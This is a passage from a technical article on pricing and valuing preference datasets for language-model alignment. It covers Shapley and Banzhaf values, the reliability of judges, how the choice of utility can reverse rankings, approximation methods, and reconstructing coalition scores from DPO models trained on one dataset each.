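Judges' results on one benchmark didn't carry over well to another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-best kappa on MT-Bench but the twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels mark objectively correct answers. The best judges did very well on JudgeBench, with Claude Opus 4.6 matching 96% of the labels. Bias toward longer answers, an older concern about judges, had nearly disappeared. The correlation between length and verdict was at most about 0.01 for all 21 models.

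Position was still a problem for some judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly identical verdicts when it repeated a test, yet the share of wins for one position was 12.5 percentage points away from an even split. Suppose a developer always puts the coalition's response in the favoured position, compares it with the base policy's response, and assumes that the base policy would win 50% against itself. If position adds the same 12.5 points to every model's win rate, A, B and C each get about 4.2 points from position alone. Showing every pair in both orders largely fixes this.

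Repeating a test many times won't remove the effect of which judge was chosen. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a judge agreed with itself on about 86% of repeated trials, while different judges agreed with each other on only 76%. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) found that, on 1,248 human-reviewed decisions about citations, judges with similar overall accuracy differed substantially in how often they passed bad citations and how often they failed good ones. Similarly, two equally accurate judges of preference data would give C quite different amounts of credit if one were too tolerant of harmful answers and the other too tolerant of needless refusals.

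Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different providers. If three leading judges all rank C last, their agreement is stronger evidence than one verdict but weaker than three independent verdicts.

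### Reasonable changes that reverse the order

Diehl and Wilson describe three kinds of ambiguity that remain even with a perfect scorer. Each has little or no effect on which final model the developer chooses, but can shift credit between contributors.

**Score transformation.** An increasing function of the score, such as the squaring mentioned earlier, keeps the models in order but can still put C first. The squared utilities are 36 for A, 36 for B, 4 for C, 49 for A and B, 100 for each pair with C, and 144 for all three, which gives Shapley values of 44.8, 44.8 and 54.3. With three players, the gap between the values of A and C is

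$$\phi_A-\phi_C=\tfrac12\big[v(A)-v(C)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(A,B)-v(B,C)\big].$$

A scores 4 points higher than C when each is used alone and 3 points lower when each is combined with B, so A's Shapley value is half a point higher. Squaring the scores turns the 4-point gap into 32 and the 3-point gap into 51, because it stretches differences between high scores more than differences between low ones. Raising the scores to any power above about 1.37 puts C ahead. In regression, researchers make this kind of choice whenever they report mean squared error or its square root. A developer could argue that revenue rises faster than the test score, which favours C, or that it levels off, which favours A.

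**Small coalitions.** Since training may not make much sense on very little data, the developer may prefer to give small coalitions the score of the untrained base policy. Then somebody has to say what counts as small. Diehl and Wilson point out that OpenDataVal, a popular software package, ignores coalitions of fewer than five examples by default, whatever the dataset or the learning algorithm. With A, B and C at 60,000, 30,000 and 10,000 triples, several rules are plausible:

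| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train every coalition | 4.17 | 4.17 | 3.67 |
| Treat coalitions under 20,000 triples as untrained | 4.50 | 4.50 | 3.00 |
| Treat coalitions under 35,000 triples as untrained | 5.50 | 2.50 | 4.00 |
| Treat single datasets as untrained | 3.50 | 3.50 | 5.00 |

The full model scores 12 points under all four rules. C comes last under the first two and first under the last. With a threshold in triples, C loses the 2 points it earns alone. With a threshold in datasets, A and B also lose the 6 points each earns alone, which were most of their advantage. A and B have identical scores under the first two rules but different scores under the third.

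**The cost of different errors.** For yes-or-no predictions, Diehl and Wilson use the net benefit

$$\mathrm{NB}(p;S)=T(S)-\frac{p}{1-p}\,F(S),$$

where $T$ is the true positive rate, $F$ is the false positive rate and $p$ sets the price of a false alarm. At $p=0.5$, a false alarm costs as much as a correct detection earns, and at $p=0.6$ it costs one and a half times as much. An aligned model faces a similar trade-off between refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones. People rarely agree on the exact price, and it affects how much a dataset of refusals is worth.

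### How an evaluator can search for a favourable utility

A developer could favour one vendor without falsifying any scores. Once it has trained the models and measured the eight utilities, trying another transformation or threshold takes only a few subtractions. It could favour A by announcing the threshold of 35,000 triples, or C by saying that no single dataset is enough for alignment. Both rules sound reasonable, and a vendor who saw only the announced rule couldn't tell that the developer had tried others.

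Diehl and Wilson show that such a search remains feasible with many contributors. A semivalue is a weighted sum over coalition sizes, so the evaluator can store, for each contributor and each size, the average score with and without that contributor. To test a threshold, the evaluator replaces the averages below it with the base score. If there are several possible fallback procedures, the evaluator can pick the best one for the favoured group at each size separately, instead of trying every combination. The most favourable penalty for a false alarm is even easier to find. The group's total value is linear in $p/(1-p)$, so this penalty is always at one end of the permitted range.

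Their experiments measured how much there is to gain. They valued individual records in three classification and two regression datasets, and scaled the payouts so that the average record received one share. On credit data, varying the small-coalition threshold up to a tenth of the dataset could move the median record's payout by about 5 shares, and some payouts by up to 15. For 2% to 5% of records, the choice of utility also determined whether a rule that drops the lowest-valued tenth of the data would remove them.

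In the running game, A's share varies from 3.5 to 5.5 points depending on the threshold rule, a range equal to half an average share. Whole datasets may well be less sensitive than single records, but half an average share would be a lot of money in a $500,000 contract. When Diehl and Wilson changed the threshold, the Banzhaf value was much more stable than the Shapley value because it gives small coalitions less weight. It was about as unstable as the Shapley value when they transformed the scores or changed the penalty for errors.

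### When a ranking survives a change of utility

An honest developer can use the same recalculations to check whether a ranking is reliable. Tamine and colleagues did this for eight classification datasets in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*. They ranked training points by Shapley value, once with accuracy as the utility and once with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives that the model finds. They then compared the two rankings by Kendall correlation, which is 1 if the rankings agree on the order of every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair and 0 if they agree on half.

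| Dataset | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| BREAST | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| HEART | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| TITANIC | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| CREDIT | −0.47 | 0.87 |
| POL | 0.67 | 0.40 |

The two utilities ranked about 97% of pairs in the same order on the BREAST data but disagreed on nearly three pairs in four on the CREDIT data, although both utilities are standard measures of the same classifier. The Banzhaf value was more stable on seven of the eight datasets, all except POL.

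Agreement between two utilities doesn't guarantee agreement with a third. On BREAST, where accuracy and F1 nearly coincide, the Shapley rankings under accuracy and under negative log-loss had a correlation of −0.59. Log-loss depends on how confident each prediction is, while accuracy depends only on which side of a threshold it falls. Average reward and held-out preference accuracy differ in a similar way, so they may rank preference datasets differently.

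The paper also introduces the spatial signature, a plot that shows when a ranking will change. With two basic utilities, such as helpfulness and safety, each source is a point whose coordinates are its values under the two utilities. In the running game, A and B are both at $(3.5,\,0.67)$ and C is at $(0,\,3.67)$.

Weights of $\nu$ on helpfulness and $1-\nu$ on safety then define an arrow, $(\nu,1-\nu)$, and the ranking is the order of the points along it. The ranking changes only when the arrow turns past the perpendicular to the line through two points, which swaps those two sources. As before, A and C swap at $\nu=6/13$, when the arrow is 49.4 degrees from the helpfulness axis. Equal weights put it at 45 degrees, so turning it less than 5 degrees toward the safety axis is enough to put C ahead.

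Tamine and colleagues summarise stability in one number, $R_p$, which is the average angle the arrow must turn before $p$ pairs swap order, divided by the largest possible average, $\pi/4$. Values near 1 indicate a stable ranking. With 100 training points there are 4,950 pairs, so 500 swaps lower the Kendall correlation with the original ranking by about 0.2. On the CREDIT data, $R_{500}$ was 0.08 for the Shapley value and 0.82 for the Banzhaf value.

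The number averages over every direction of the arrow, including negative weights, so it can mislead a developer who has particular weights in mind. It reaches its maximum when all the points lie on one line, as they do in the running game, where A and B occupy the same point. Apart from the permanent tie between A and B, the ranking would therefore score the maximum of 1, even though a small change from equal weights could alter it. With only a few sources, it is better to report the nearest weights at which any two of them swap ranks.

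Switching to the Banzhaf value wouldn't help here either. With three players, the difference between any two players' values is the same under Shapley and Banzhaf, so both give the same ranking. Tamine and colleagues attribute the Banzhaf value's stability to the weight it puts on medium-sized coalitions, where the two utilities tended to move together, but three datasets form few such coalitions.

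All of these experiments used small classical models. Diehl and Wilson used logistic and ridge regression. Tamine and colleagues mostly used logistic regression on 100 training points, with some ridge models and small neural networks. They mention the balance of helpfulness and harmlessness only as a motivating example. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how unstable values will be for language models, though the arithmetic of squared scores and rotating arrows applies to any table of utilities.

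### Committing to a utility in advance

The developer can reduce the temptation to search, and the suspicion of it, by settling the test before anyone trains a model. Diehl and Wilson suggest reaching consensus on the specification, recording how the utility came about, and setting standards that limit the acceptable choices. They doubt that transparency alone is enough. A workable procedure for A, B and C could be as follows.

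1. **Write down the protocol.** It names the source and number of prompts, the sampling settings or candidate pool, the exact version of the scorer, the weights, the scale, the baseline and the rule for small coalitions. The developer can give the vendors a cryptographic hash of the prompts, a short code that would change if anyone edited them. The vendors can later confirm that the test is the original one, without having seen it in time to tailor their data to it.
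2. **Check the scorer against people.** Human labellers judge a sample of responses for each type of prompt. The developer reports agreement beyond chance and both kinds of error separately for helpfulness and safety, and shows an AI judge each pair in both orders.
3. **Agree on alternatives.** The parties list the other utilities that they would accept, such as a reward model from a different family or a range of weights. Listing them early matters as much as choosing the main utility early, since a developer who picks the alternatives afterwards can pick ones that agree.
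4. **Train once and keep the raw scores.** The developer stores the score of every coalition on every prompt instead of only the averages. For nine sources and 512 prompts, that is 262,144 numbers per scorer, which fit easily in one file.
5. **Recalculate everything from the same models.** In their comparisons, Tamine and colleagues kept the learning algorithm and test set fixed and reused the same sampled orders of contributors for every utility. Any change in the ranking then came from the utility and not from a new random draw. The developer reports each vendor's range, and the weights at which vendors swap places.
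6. **Decide in advance what instability means.** The contract could, for instance, treat two vendors as tied if an agreed alternative reverses their order.

A separate check is to repeat the valuation with a different learning algorithm. When Tamine and colleagues replaced logistic regression with a small neural network and kept accuracy as the utility, the two sets of Shapley rankings correlated at 0.62 to 0.82 on four datasets. For language models, this check requires new training runs, so it takes far more compute than changing the utility.

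Suppose vendors A, B and C accept any helpfulness weight from 0.4 to 0.6. At 0.4, C gets 38% of the credit and A and B get 31% each. At 0.6, C gets 24% and A and B get 38% each. The parties can't tell from the test whether A or C contributed more until they agree on a narrower range.

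## Estimating the values when every group cannot be trained

Once the models for A, B and C exist, recalculating the values for another helpfulness weight takes seconds, so nearly all the time goes into training. With $n$ sources there are $2^n-1$ coalitions to align, so each extra source roughly doubles the number of runs. Three sources need 7 runs, nine need 511 and twenty need 1,048,575. If a run takes two hours, one machine needs six weeks for nine sources and about 240 years for twenty. Repeating every run with three random seeds triples both times.

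The amount of training also depends on the training rule. In pooled training, one pass through the data for all seven models on A, B and C covers 400,000 triples, because each dataset belongs to four coalitions. Sequential training in the fixed order A, B, C covers only 160,000, because it can reuse finished models. For example, the model for A and C can start from the model for A. Sequential training still takes seven stages, however, and each new source roughly doubles the number of stages.

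### Sampling the joining orders

The standard way to save runs is permutation sampling, which uses a random selection of joining orders instead of all of them:

1. Draw a random order of the sources.
2. Start from the base policy and add the sources one at a time. After each addition, look up the coalition's score, or train and score a model if no earlier order needed that coalition.
3. Credit each source with the change in score when it joined.
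4. Repeat for $m$ orders and average each source's credits.

If $s_i$ is the standard deviation of source $i$'s credit from one order to another, the average has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\phi_i)=\frac{s_i}{\sqrt m}.$$

In the running example, A's credit has a standard deviation of 2.61 points. A standard error of 0.25 points therefore takes $(2.61/0.25)^2\approx109$ orders. Telling A and C apart takes more. Their values differ by only half a point, while the gap between their credits in a single order has a standard deviation of 3.15, so a standard error of 0.25 on the gap takes 159 orders. (Nobody would sample with three datasets, which have only six orders, but the arithmetic is the same for twenty.)

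A guarantee that holds for any game is much more demanding. Jia and colleagues give the number of orders that keeps the total error, measured as the root of the summed squared errors, below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$:

$$m=\frac{2r^2n}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2n}{\delta},$$

where $r$ is the range of the utility. With nine sources, a range of 12 points, a total error of 1 point and 95% confidence, that is about 15,000 orders, although 511 runs would give the exact answer. The observed spread of the credits is a better guide to the number of orders than this bound.

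Sampling reduces the number of coalitions, but each new one still needs a training run, because the procedure can't predict the score of a model that hasn't been trained. For nine sources, 109 random orders pass through about 360 different coalitions on average, so the developer saves less than a third of the 511 runs and might as well do them all. For twenty sources, the same 109 orders need about 1,830 runs, a tiny fraction of the roughly one million possible but still far too many for most developers.

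The standard error also doesn't include noise in the scores themselves. If the only model trained on A and C had an unlucky random seed, every order that passes through that coalition reuses the same bad score, so drawing more orders doesn't average the error away.

In 2019, Jia and colleagues reduced the number of evaluations by adapting group testing, which checks pooled samples instead of individual ones. Their method scores random coalitions and uses each score to estimate the differences in value between all pairs of players at once. The number of evaluations then grows in proportion to $n(\log n)^2$ instead of $n^2\log n$. This is a large reduction for thousands of data points, but each evaluation is still a training run, so later work mostly tried to reduce the compute each run needs or avoid the runs altogether.

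### Smaller models as stand-ins

A developer can calculate the values on a proxy, a small model that trains quickly, and assume that the sources would have similar shares on the large model. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, used logistic regression on simple word features as the proxy for a language model. They sampled 64 orders and cached the coalition scores. With few sources, the cache avoids many repeated evaluations. For nine sources, 64 orders involve 576 evaluations, which is more than the number of possible coalitions, but they cover only about 270 different coalitions.

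The result is each source's exact or estimated share of the proxy's performance. Xu and colleagues found that their proxy-based gains agreed strongly with realised utility, but they defined realised utility with the same proxy, and they acknowledge that the agreement shows only internal consistency. They also multiply the gains by a scaling factor to express them at the target model's size, but the factor is the same for every source, so it can't correct a wrong ranking.

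Proxies may be unreliable for preference data. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a preference pair that helps one model can harm another. The pairs selected as useful for different models overlapped more within a model family than across families. A small model from the same family as the large model is therefore a safer proxy than a different kind of model, and a word-feature classifier is probably a poor one because it can't write a response. The developer can check a proxy by training the large model on a few coalitions and comparing its scores with the proxy's.

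### Approximations for many data owners

Another approach keeps the target model but replaces most coalitions with random mixtures of data. In DU-Shapley, a method by Garrido-Lucero, Heymann and colleagues (2023), in *DU-Shapley*, source $i$ joins mixtures of increasing size drawn from everyone else's data:

$$\psi_i=\frac1n\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\big[v(D^{(k)}\cup D_i)-v(D^{(k)})\big].$$

Here $D_i$ is the source's own dataset, and $D^{(k)}$ is a random sample of the other sources' data, $k$ times as large as their average dataset. Estimating the values takes 145 training runs for nine sources and 761 for twenty, if the developer doesn't repeat runs that several sources share.

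This approximation works well if only the amount of data matters, because a random mixture is then as good as a real coalition of the same size. It can fail when the model learns different things from different datasets. For A, the middle term of the sum uses 20,000 triples, about 15,000 from B and 5,000 from C. Suppose such small mixtures score as well as the complete datasets they come from. A then adds 6 points alone, 2 to the mixture and 2 to B and C together, for an average of 3.33. B also gets 3.33, and C gets 4. The values add up to 10.67 instead of 12, and C ranks first instead of last. The approximation leaves out the cases in which A joins only B or only C.

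Garrido-Lucero and colleagues tested the method on logistic regression and boosted decision trees with 10 and 20 players, where they could also compute exact values. For 20 players on a bank-marketing dataset, the mean squared error was 0.004, compared with 0.06 for ordinary sampling with the same number of sampled terms. They warn that the method may work poorly when some players have much larger datasets than others, which may apply here because A is six times as large as C.

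*An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* asks what happens to one dataset's value as more and more owners join. For smooth utilities that depend on the mix of data, it shows that the value approaches

$$\frac{n_i}{\bar n}\,c_i\,\frac{H_{n-1}}{n},\qquad H_{n-1}=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{n-1},$$

where $n_i$ is the dataset's size, $\bar n$ is the average size, and $c_i$ measures how much the utility gains as the mix shifts towards that dataset. A dataset with the same mix as everyone else's has $c_i=0$. The last factor is 0.30 for nine owners, 0.18 for twenty and 0.05 for a hundred.

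An estimate therefore has to become more precise as the number of owners grows, or its error will be much larger than the value. For $n$ owners, the paper's guarantee for permutation sampling requires the number of orders to grow faster than $n^2/\log^2 n$, which is about ten times as large for 100 owners as for 20. DU-Shapley's relative error also approaches zero as the number of owners grows, so it has firmer support for large markets than the example with A, B and C suggests.

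The theory is less useful when there are only a few vendors, because the terms it leaves out are smaller than the main one only by a factor of roughly $\log n$, which is 2.2 for nine vendors. The paper's experiment used simulated data with up to 3,500 owners. Its assumptions don't cover utilities that come from complex training procedures, such as aligning a language model.

### Following the gradients of one run

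In-Run Data Shapley avoids retraining by assigning credit during the run that produces the final model. Training changes a model in many small steps, each based on a batch of examples. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) treats each step as a separate game. The players are the examples in the batch, and a subset's utility is how much the validation loss would fall if only that subset contributed to the step. Because Shapley values are additive, an example's value for the whole run is the sum of its values from each step.

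Because each step is small, calculus can replace the comparison of subsets. The gradient of a loss shows how the loss changes as the model's parameters change. If $w_t$ is the set of parameters at step $t$ and $\eta_t$ is the step size, the value of example $z$ in that step is approximately

$$\phi_z^{(t)}\approx\eta_t\,\nabla\ell_{\text{val}}(w_t)\cdot\nabla\ell(w_t,z).$$

The product is positive when a step that reduces the loss on $z$ also reduces the validation loss. A more exact version adds a term for interactions between examples, so that near-copies in a batch share credit. Wang and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on general text and found that the simple version misestimated the change in loss by less than 10%, and the more exact one by less than 4%. The simple version took about as long as ordinary training, and the more exact one about twice as long.

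With In-Run Data Shapley, a vendor's score is the sum of its examples' scores, because the approximated games involve at most pairs of examples and the Shapley value splits the worth of a pair equally. A vendor therefore gains nothing by splitting its data between two companies. Shapley values don't add up this way in general. Garrido-Lucero and colleagues give an example in which a test awards a point only if the training data contains both $x_1$ and $x_2$. One owner has $x_1$, another has $x_2$, and a third has two copies of $x_2$. When each dataset is valued as a whole, the second and third owners' datasets are worth 1/6 each, but adding up the values of single points gives the third owner twice as much as the second.

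However, the method measures something different from the table of coalitions. At every step, it starts from the parameters that training on all the data has produced, so it never evaluates a model trained without A from the start. Suppose the comparisons in A and B are equally useful, and the developer shuffles them together. A fills twice as many places in the batches, so it gets about twice B's score, whereas the coalition table gives them equal values.

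Wang and colleagues consider the focus on one run an advantage because people usually care about the model they deploy, whereas retraining measures average contributions to a learning procedure. That is reasonable if the vendors have agreed to divide one run's improvement. The evaluation must use a differentiable loss, such as the loss on held-out preferences, and the validation data must be ready before training. The formula doesn't work with a judge's win rate or the reward of the best of 16 candidates.

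The original method also assumes plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step is a sum of the examples' gradients. Language models are usually trained with Adam, which rescales each step using a running record of earlier gradients. In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated retraining-based values for the same examples under both optimisers and found a correlation of only 0.06 between the two sets. Some of that disagreement may be noise, because values for single examples are hard to estimate. Values from their Adam version had a correlation above 0.99 with measured changes in utility, and training ran at about 95% of its normal speed. For the SGD formula, they report correlations of 0.11 in one comparison and 0.74 in another, so its reliability under Adam is unclear.

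### Influence functions for preference data

An influence function estimates what would happen to a finished model if one training example counted slightly more. If $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, the estimated benefit of example $z$ is

$$I(z)=\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z).$$

Some papers reverse the sign, so that harmful examples have positive scores. A language model's Hessian is far too large to compute, so every practical method approximates it. Zhang and colleagues replace it with the identity matrix, which leaves the same gradient product that In-Run Data Shapley uses, but computed at one checkpoint instead of over the whole run.

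Influence scores are mainly used to find bad labels. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of preference data is noisy. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether influence scores can find labels that reflect a labeller's bias. They flipped 6.56% of the labels in a set of 15,000 comparisons to favour long answers, trained a reward model on the result and ranked the comparisons by influence. A random flipped comparison ranked as more harmful than a random untouched one about 80% of the time. For labels flipped to favour flattering or overly agreeable answers, the figure was 71%. Other scoring methods reached about 60%.

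In the original data, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 comparisons that looked most harmful to be mislabelled, against 13 of 100 chosen at random. For 100,000 comparisons, as many as A, B and C contain together, compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours and the final calculation took 92 seconds, which is worthwhile for a vendor who wants to clean a dataset. But the scores depend heavily on the validation set. When Min and colleagues drew the validation set from a different preference dataset, the figure for long answers fell from 80% to 62%.

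Influence scores don't divide credit fairly, though detecting errors doesn't require that. They approximate leave-one-out values, and even exact leave-one-out values would rank C first instead of last. Removing a whole dataset is also a much larger change than the tiny reweighting the formula describes, so adding up 60,000 influence scores may not predict the effect of removing A.

Influence scores aren't shares of a total either. If training has reached the exact minimum of the training loss, the examples' gradients cancel out, so their influence scores add up to zero however much the model has improved. The sum is zero because increasing every example's weight equally leaves the best model unchanged. Real training stops before that point, but nothing guarantees that the scores will add up to the 12 points that the vendors want to divide.

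A high score may not identify the best data. Zhang and colleagues sorted 5,000 preference pairs into thirds by influence and continued DPO training on each third. The lowest third made the model worse on test data. The highest third at first reduced the test loss but later raised it, which they attribute to overfitting. The middle third gave the steadiest improvement. A contract that paid in proportion to influence would have paid most for the highest third. Calculating influence took about ten hours for a model with a billion parameters. A faster substitute that needed no gradients took five minutes, and about 70% to 77% of its selection matched the selection made by influence.

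### What each method requires and preserves

The table gives the number of runs on the target model, assuming 109 orders for permutation sampling.

| Method | Runs, 9 sources | Runs, 20 sources | Access needed | Shapley axioms that hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every coalition | 511 | 1,048,575 | Data, training and scoring | All four |
| Permutation sampling | About 360 | About 1,830 | Data, training and scoring | All except symmetry, which holds on average |
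| Proxy model | 0 | 0 | Data and a small model | All four for the proxy, if it covers every coalition |
| DU-Shapley | 145 | 761 | Data, training on mixtures and scoring | Additivity |
| In-Run Data Shapley | 1 | 1 | Gradients at every step and a validation loss | All four for one run's change in loss, approximately |
| Influence functions | 1 | 1 | Gradients of the finished model and a validation loss | Roughly those of leave-one-out, without efficiency |

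Permutation sampling preserves efficiency exactly, because the credits in each order add up to the full gain. Two interchangeable sources can still get different estimates if one joins early more often by chance. Pairing each sampled order with its reverse removes this difference only when there are two sources. With more sources, the difference shrinks as the developer samples more orders.

With three vendors, the developer should train all seven models. With nine, insisting on the agreed test would require hundreds of runs. The developer could use a single run instead, but would have to replace the test with a validation loss. Tamine and colleagues' reconstruction from singleton models needs nine runs and can still use a reward model to score each coalition, but it relies on an assumption about how the effects of separate training runs combine.

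## Recovering every group's score from one model per dataset

With reconstruction, nine sources need only nine alignment runs because, in theory, a dataset changes the model in the same way regardless of what the model learned before. If aligning the base policy on A triples the odds of one response against another, then aligning on A after C triples them too. The developer can therefore measure each dataset's effect once and combine the effects by arithmetic. Tamine and colleagues first derived this for DPO, as a sum of reward models, and later extended it to direct alignment algorithms in general. The result describes sequential training, so it is an approximation, even in theory, if the developer pools the data.

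### Why the starting model drops out

Take one source $i$ and write its loss with an arbitrary score function $f(x,y)$ in place of the log-policy ratio:

$$R_i(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim P_i}\Big[g\big(\beta[f(x,y^+)-f(x,y^-)]\big)\Big].$$

Here $P_i$ is the distribution that the source's triples come from. The reference policy no longer appears, because it entered the loss only through the log-policy ratio. Let $f_i$ be a minimiser of $R_i$. The theorem assumes that $f_i$ exists, takes finite values, and is unique up to an additive constant for each prompt.

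Now choose any reference policy $\pi$ that gives every response a positive probability, and define a new policy

$$T_i(\pi)(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,\exp f_i(x,y)}{Z_{i,\pi}(x)},$$

where $Z_{i,\pi}(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The log-policy ratio of the new policy is $f_i(x,y)-\log Z_{i,\pi}(x)$. The second term is the same for both responses in a triple, so it cancels, and the policy's loss is exactly $R_i(f_i)$. No other policy can have a lower loss, because every policy's log-policy ratio is itself one of the functions $f$ that $f_i$ had to beat. $T_i(\pi)$ is therefore the result of perfect training on source $i$, and by the uniqueness assumption it is the only one.

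So perfect training multiplies each response's probability by $\exp f_i(x,y)$ and rescales, whichever policy it starts from. A second stage multiplies by the next source's factor, and after every source in a coalition $S$ has had its stage, the policy is

$$\pi_S(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_S(x)}\Big(\prod_{j\in S}e^{f_j(x,y)}\Big)\,\pi_0(y\mid x),$$

where $Z_S(x)$ does the rescaling. The order of the factors makes no difference to a product, so the order of the stages makes no difference to the final policy.

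Nobody observes $f_i$ directly, but the singleton model reveals it up to a constant. Write $h_i(x,y)$ for that model's log-policy ratio, measured against the base policy. It equals $f_i(x,y)-\log Z_i(x)$, where $Z_i$ is short for $Z_{i,\pi_0}$. Adding these ratios to the base policy's log-probability gives the reconstruction formula:

$$\hat s_S(x,y)=\sum_{j\in S}h_j(x,y)+\log\pi_0(y\mid x)=\log\pi_S(y\mid x)+c_S(x).$$

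The leftover term, $c_S(x)=\log Z_S(x)-\sum_{i\in S}\log Z_i(x)$, depends on the coalition and the prompt but not on the response.

The argument requires a loss that depends only on differences between log-policy ratios. Some developers add a supervised term to DPO that directly rewards a high probability for the preferred response. That term depends on the response's absolute probability, and therefore on the model the stage started from, so the effects of separate runs are no longer guaranteed to add up.

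### Two datasets and three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a risky answer, a careful answer and a refusal. A's labellers choose either answer over the refusal 75% of the time and are evenly split between the two answers. C's labellers choose the careful answer or the refusal over the risky answer 75% of the time and are evenly split between those two. With DPO and $\beta=1$, a 75% preference triples the model's odds of giving the preferred response rather than the other one.

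| | Risky answer | Careful answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| Factor from A | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Factor from C | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Aligned on A alone | 0.625 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Aligned on C alone | 0.250 | 0.300 | 0.450 |
| Aligned on A then C, or C then A | 0.357 | 0.429 | 0.214 |

Training on dataset C triples the odds of a refusal against the risky answer, whether it starts from the base policy (0.6 to 1.8) or from the model aligned on dataset A (0.2 to 0.6).

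We can get the last row without training on both datasets by multiplying the two singleton probabilities for each response and dividing by the base probability. This gives 0.3125, 0.375 and 0.1875, which add up to 0.875 instead of 1. Dividing each by 0.875 gives the probabilities in the table. The reconstructed scores are the logarithms of the values before this last division, −1.163, −0.981 and −1.674. Each is 0.134 below the true log-probability, and this difference is $c_S(x) = \log 0.875$.

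The careful answer ranks first only when the model has learned from both datasets. If the test gives one point for ranking it first, the base policy and both singleton models score 0, the coalition scores 1, and A and C each have a Shapley value of 0.5. The formula can recover this result because it uses the scores of all three responses. The top-ranked response from each singleton model would not be enough, since A's model ranks the risky answer first and C's ranks the refusal first.

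### Which tests the unknown constant spoils

The developer doesn't know $c_S(x)$, so the evaluation task has to give the same result without it. If $\mathcal V$ turns a table of scores into a utility, the condition is

$$\mathcal V(s+c)=\mathcal V(s)\quad\text{for every function } c(x) \text{ of the prompt alone.}$$

Tamine and colleagues call this shift invariance. It holds for any task that only compares responses to the same prompt. It would not hold for a test that gave a point whenever the careful answer's probability exceeded 0.4, because the true probability is 0.429 but the unscaled reconstruction gives 0.375.

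| Evaluation task | Shift-invariant? | Can the developer compute it from the base and singleton models? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the best-scored response in a fixed set | Yes | Yes |
| Held-out preference accuracy | Yes | Yes |
| Average reward over a fixed set, weighted by relative probability | Yes | Yes |
| Average reward of newly written responses | Yes | Not directly |
| Probability of a given model answer | No | Not directly |
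| Preference accuracy with scores divided by length | No | Not directly |

The last row is easy to get wrong, because people often divide a response's log-probability by its number of tokens so that long responses don't lose automatically. Suppose a 10-token response has a log-probability of −20 and a 20-token response has −42. The short one scores higher per token, at −2.0 against −2.1. If the unknown constant is −4, the reconstructed scores are −24 and −46, and the long one now scores higher per token, at −2.3 against −2.4. Tamine and colleagues therefore reconstruct scores from undivided log-probabilities, and divide by length only when they choose a checkpoint.

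Tasks that pass need little further computation. With nine sources, the base policy and the nine singleton models each score the 8,192 fixed candidates once, for a total of 81,920 evaluations. The rest is addition and reward lookups. Adding a tenth source would create 512 new coalitions but require only one more training run.

Reconstruction gives $v(S)$ for every coalition $S$, so the same models can also be used to compute any other semivalue or the least core. With twenty sources, the developer could still sample joining orders instead of evaluating all of the roughly one million coalitions, and evaluating a new coalition would no longer require training a model.

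Training only one model per dataset makes each run matter more. An unlucky run for dataset A affects the reconstructed score of every coalition that contains A, which is half of them, whereas it would affect only one score if the developer retrained every coalition.

### Why the formula can't write a response

A language model writes one token at a time, so it needs the probability of each possible next token. The formula scores only complete responses. Getting from one to the other requires a sum. If $u$ is the text so far and $a$ is a possible next token, then

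$$\pi_S(a\mid x,u)=\frac{\sum_{y\text{ beginning }ua}\exp\hat s_S(x,y)}{\sum_b\sum_{y\text{ beginning }ub}\exp\hat s_S(x,y)}.$$

The unknown constant cancels, but each sum runs over every way of finishing the response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{300}$ responses of 64 tokens.

The shortcut of applying the formula to next-token probabilities and rescaling at every step usually produces a different model. Suppose the base policy is equally likely to begin with "Sure" or "Sorry", and then equally likely to give a long or a short answer. Aligning on A changes only what follows "Sure", making the long answer 90% likely. Aligning on C makes the short answer 90% likely there instead.

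| Complete response | Base policy | A's model | C's model | Reconstructed, before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure", long | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| "Sure", short | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| "Sorry", long | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Sorry", short | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The correct coalition policy begins with "Sure" in $0.18/0.68$ of cases, or about 26%, because either A or C strongly discourages each way of continuing. The shortcut gives 50%, because both singleton models still match the base policy at the first word. Tamine and colleagues show that the two methods agree only in special cases, such as when the sum over continuations is the same for every next token.

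The developer can partly get around this problem when estimating the average reward of new responses. They can sample responses from the base policy, weight each by $\prod_{i\in S}\pi_i(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)$, and take the weighted average of their rewards. With enough samples, this converges on the coalition policy's average reward, and the average weight converges on the missing constant, $\exp c_S(x)$. With only 16 samples, the estimate is very unreliable because one response can largely determine it. A response whose summed log-policy ratio is 5 higher than the others' gets about 148 times the weight of any other.

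### Adding outputs and adding weights

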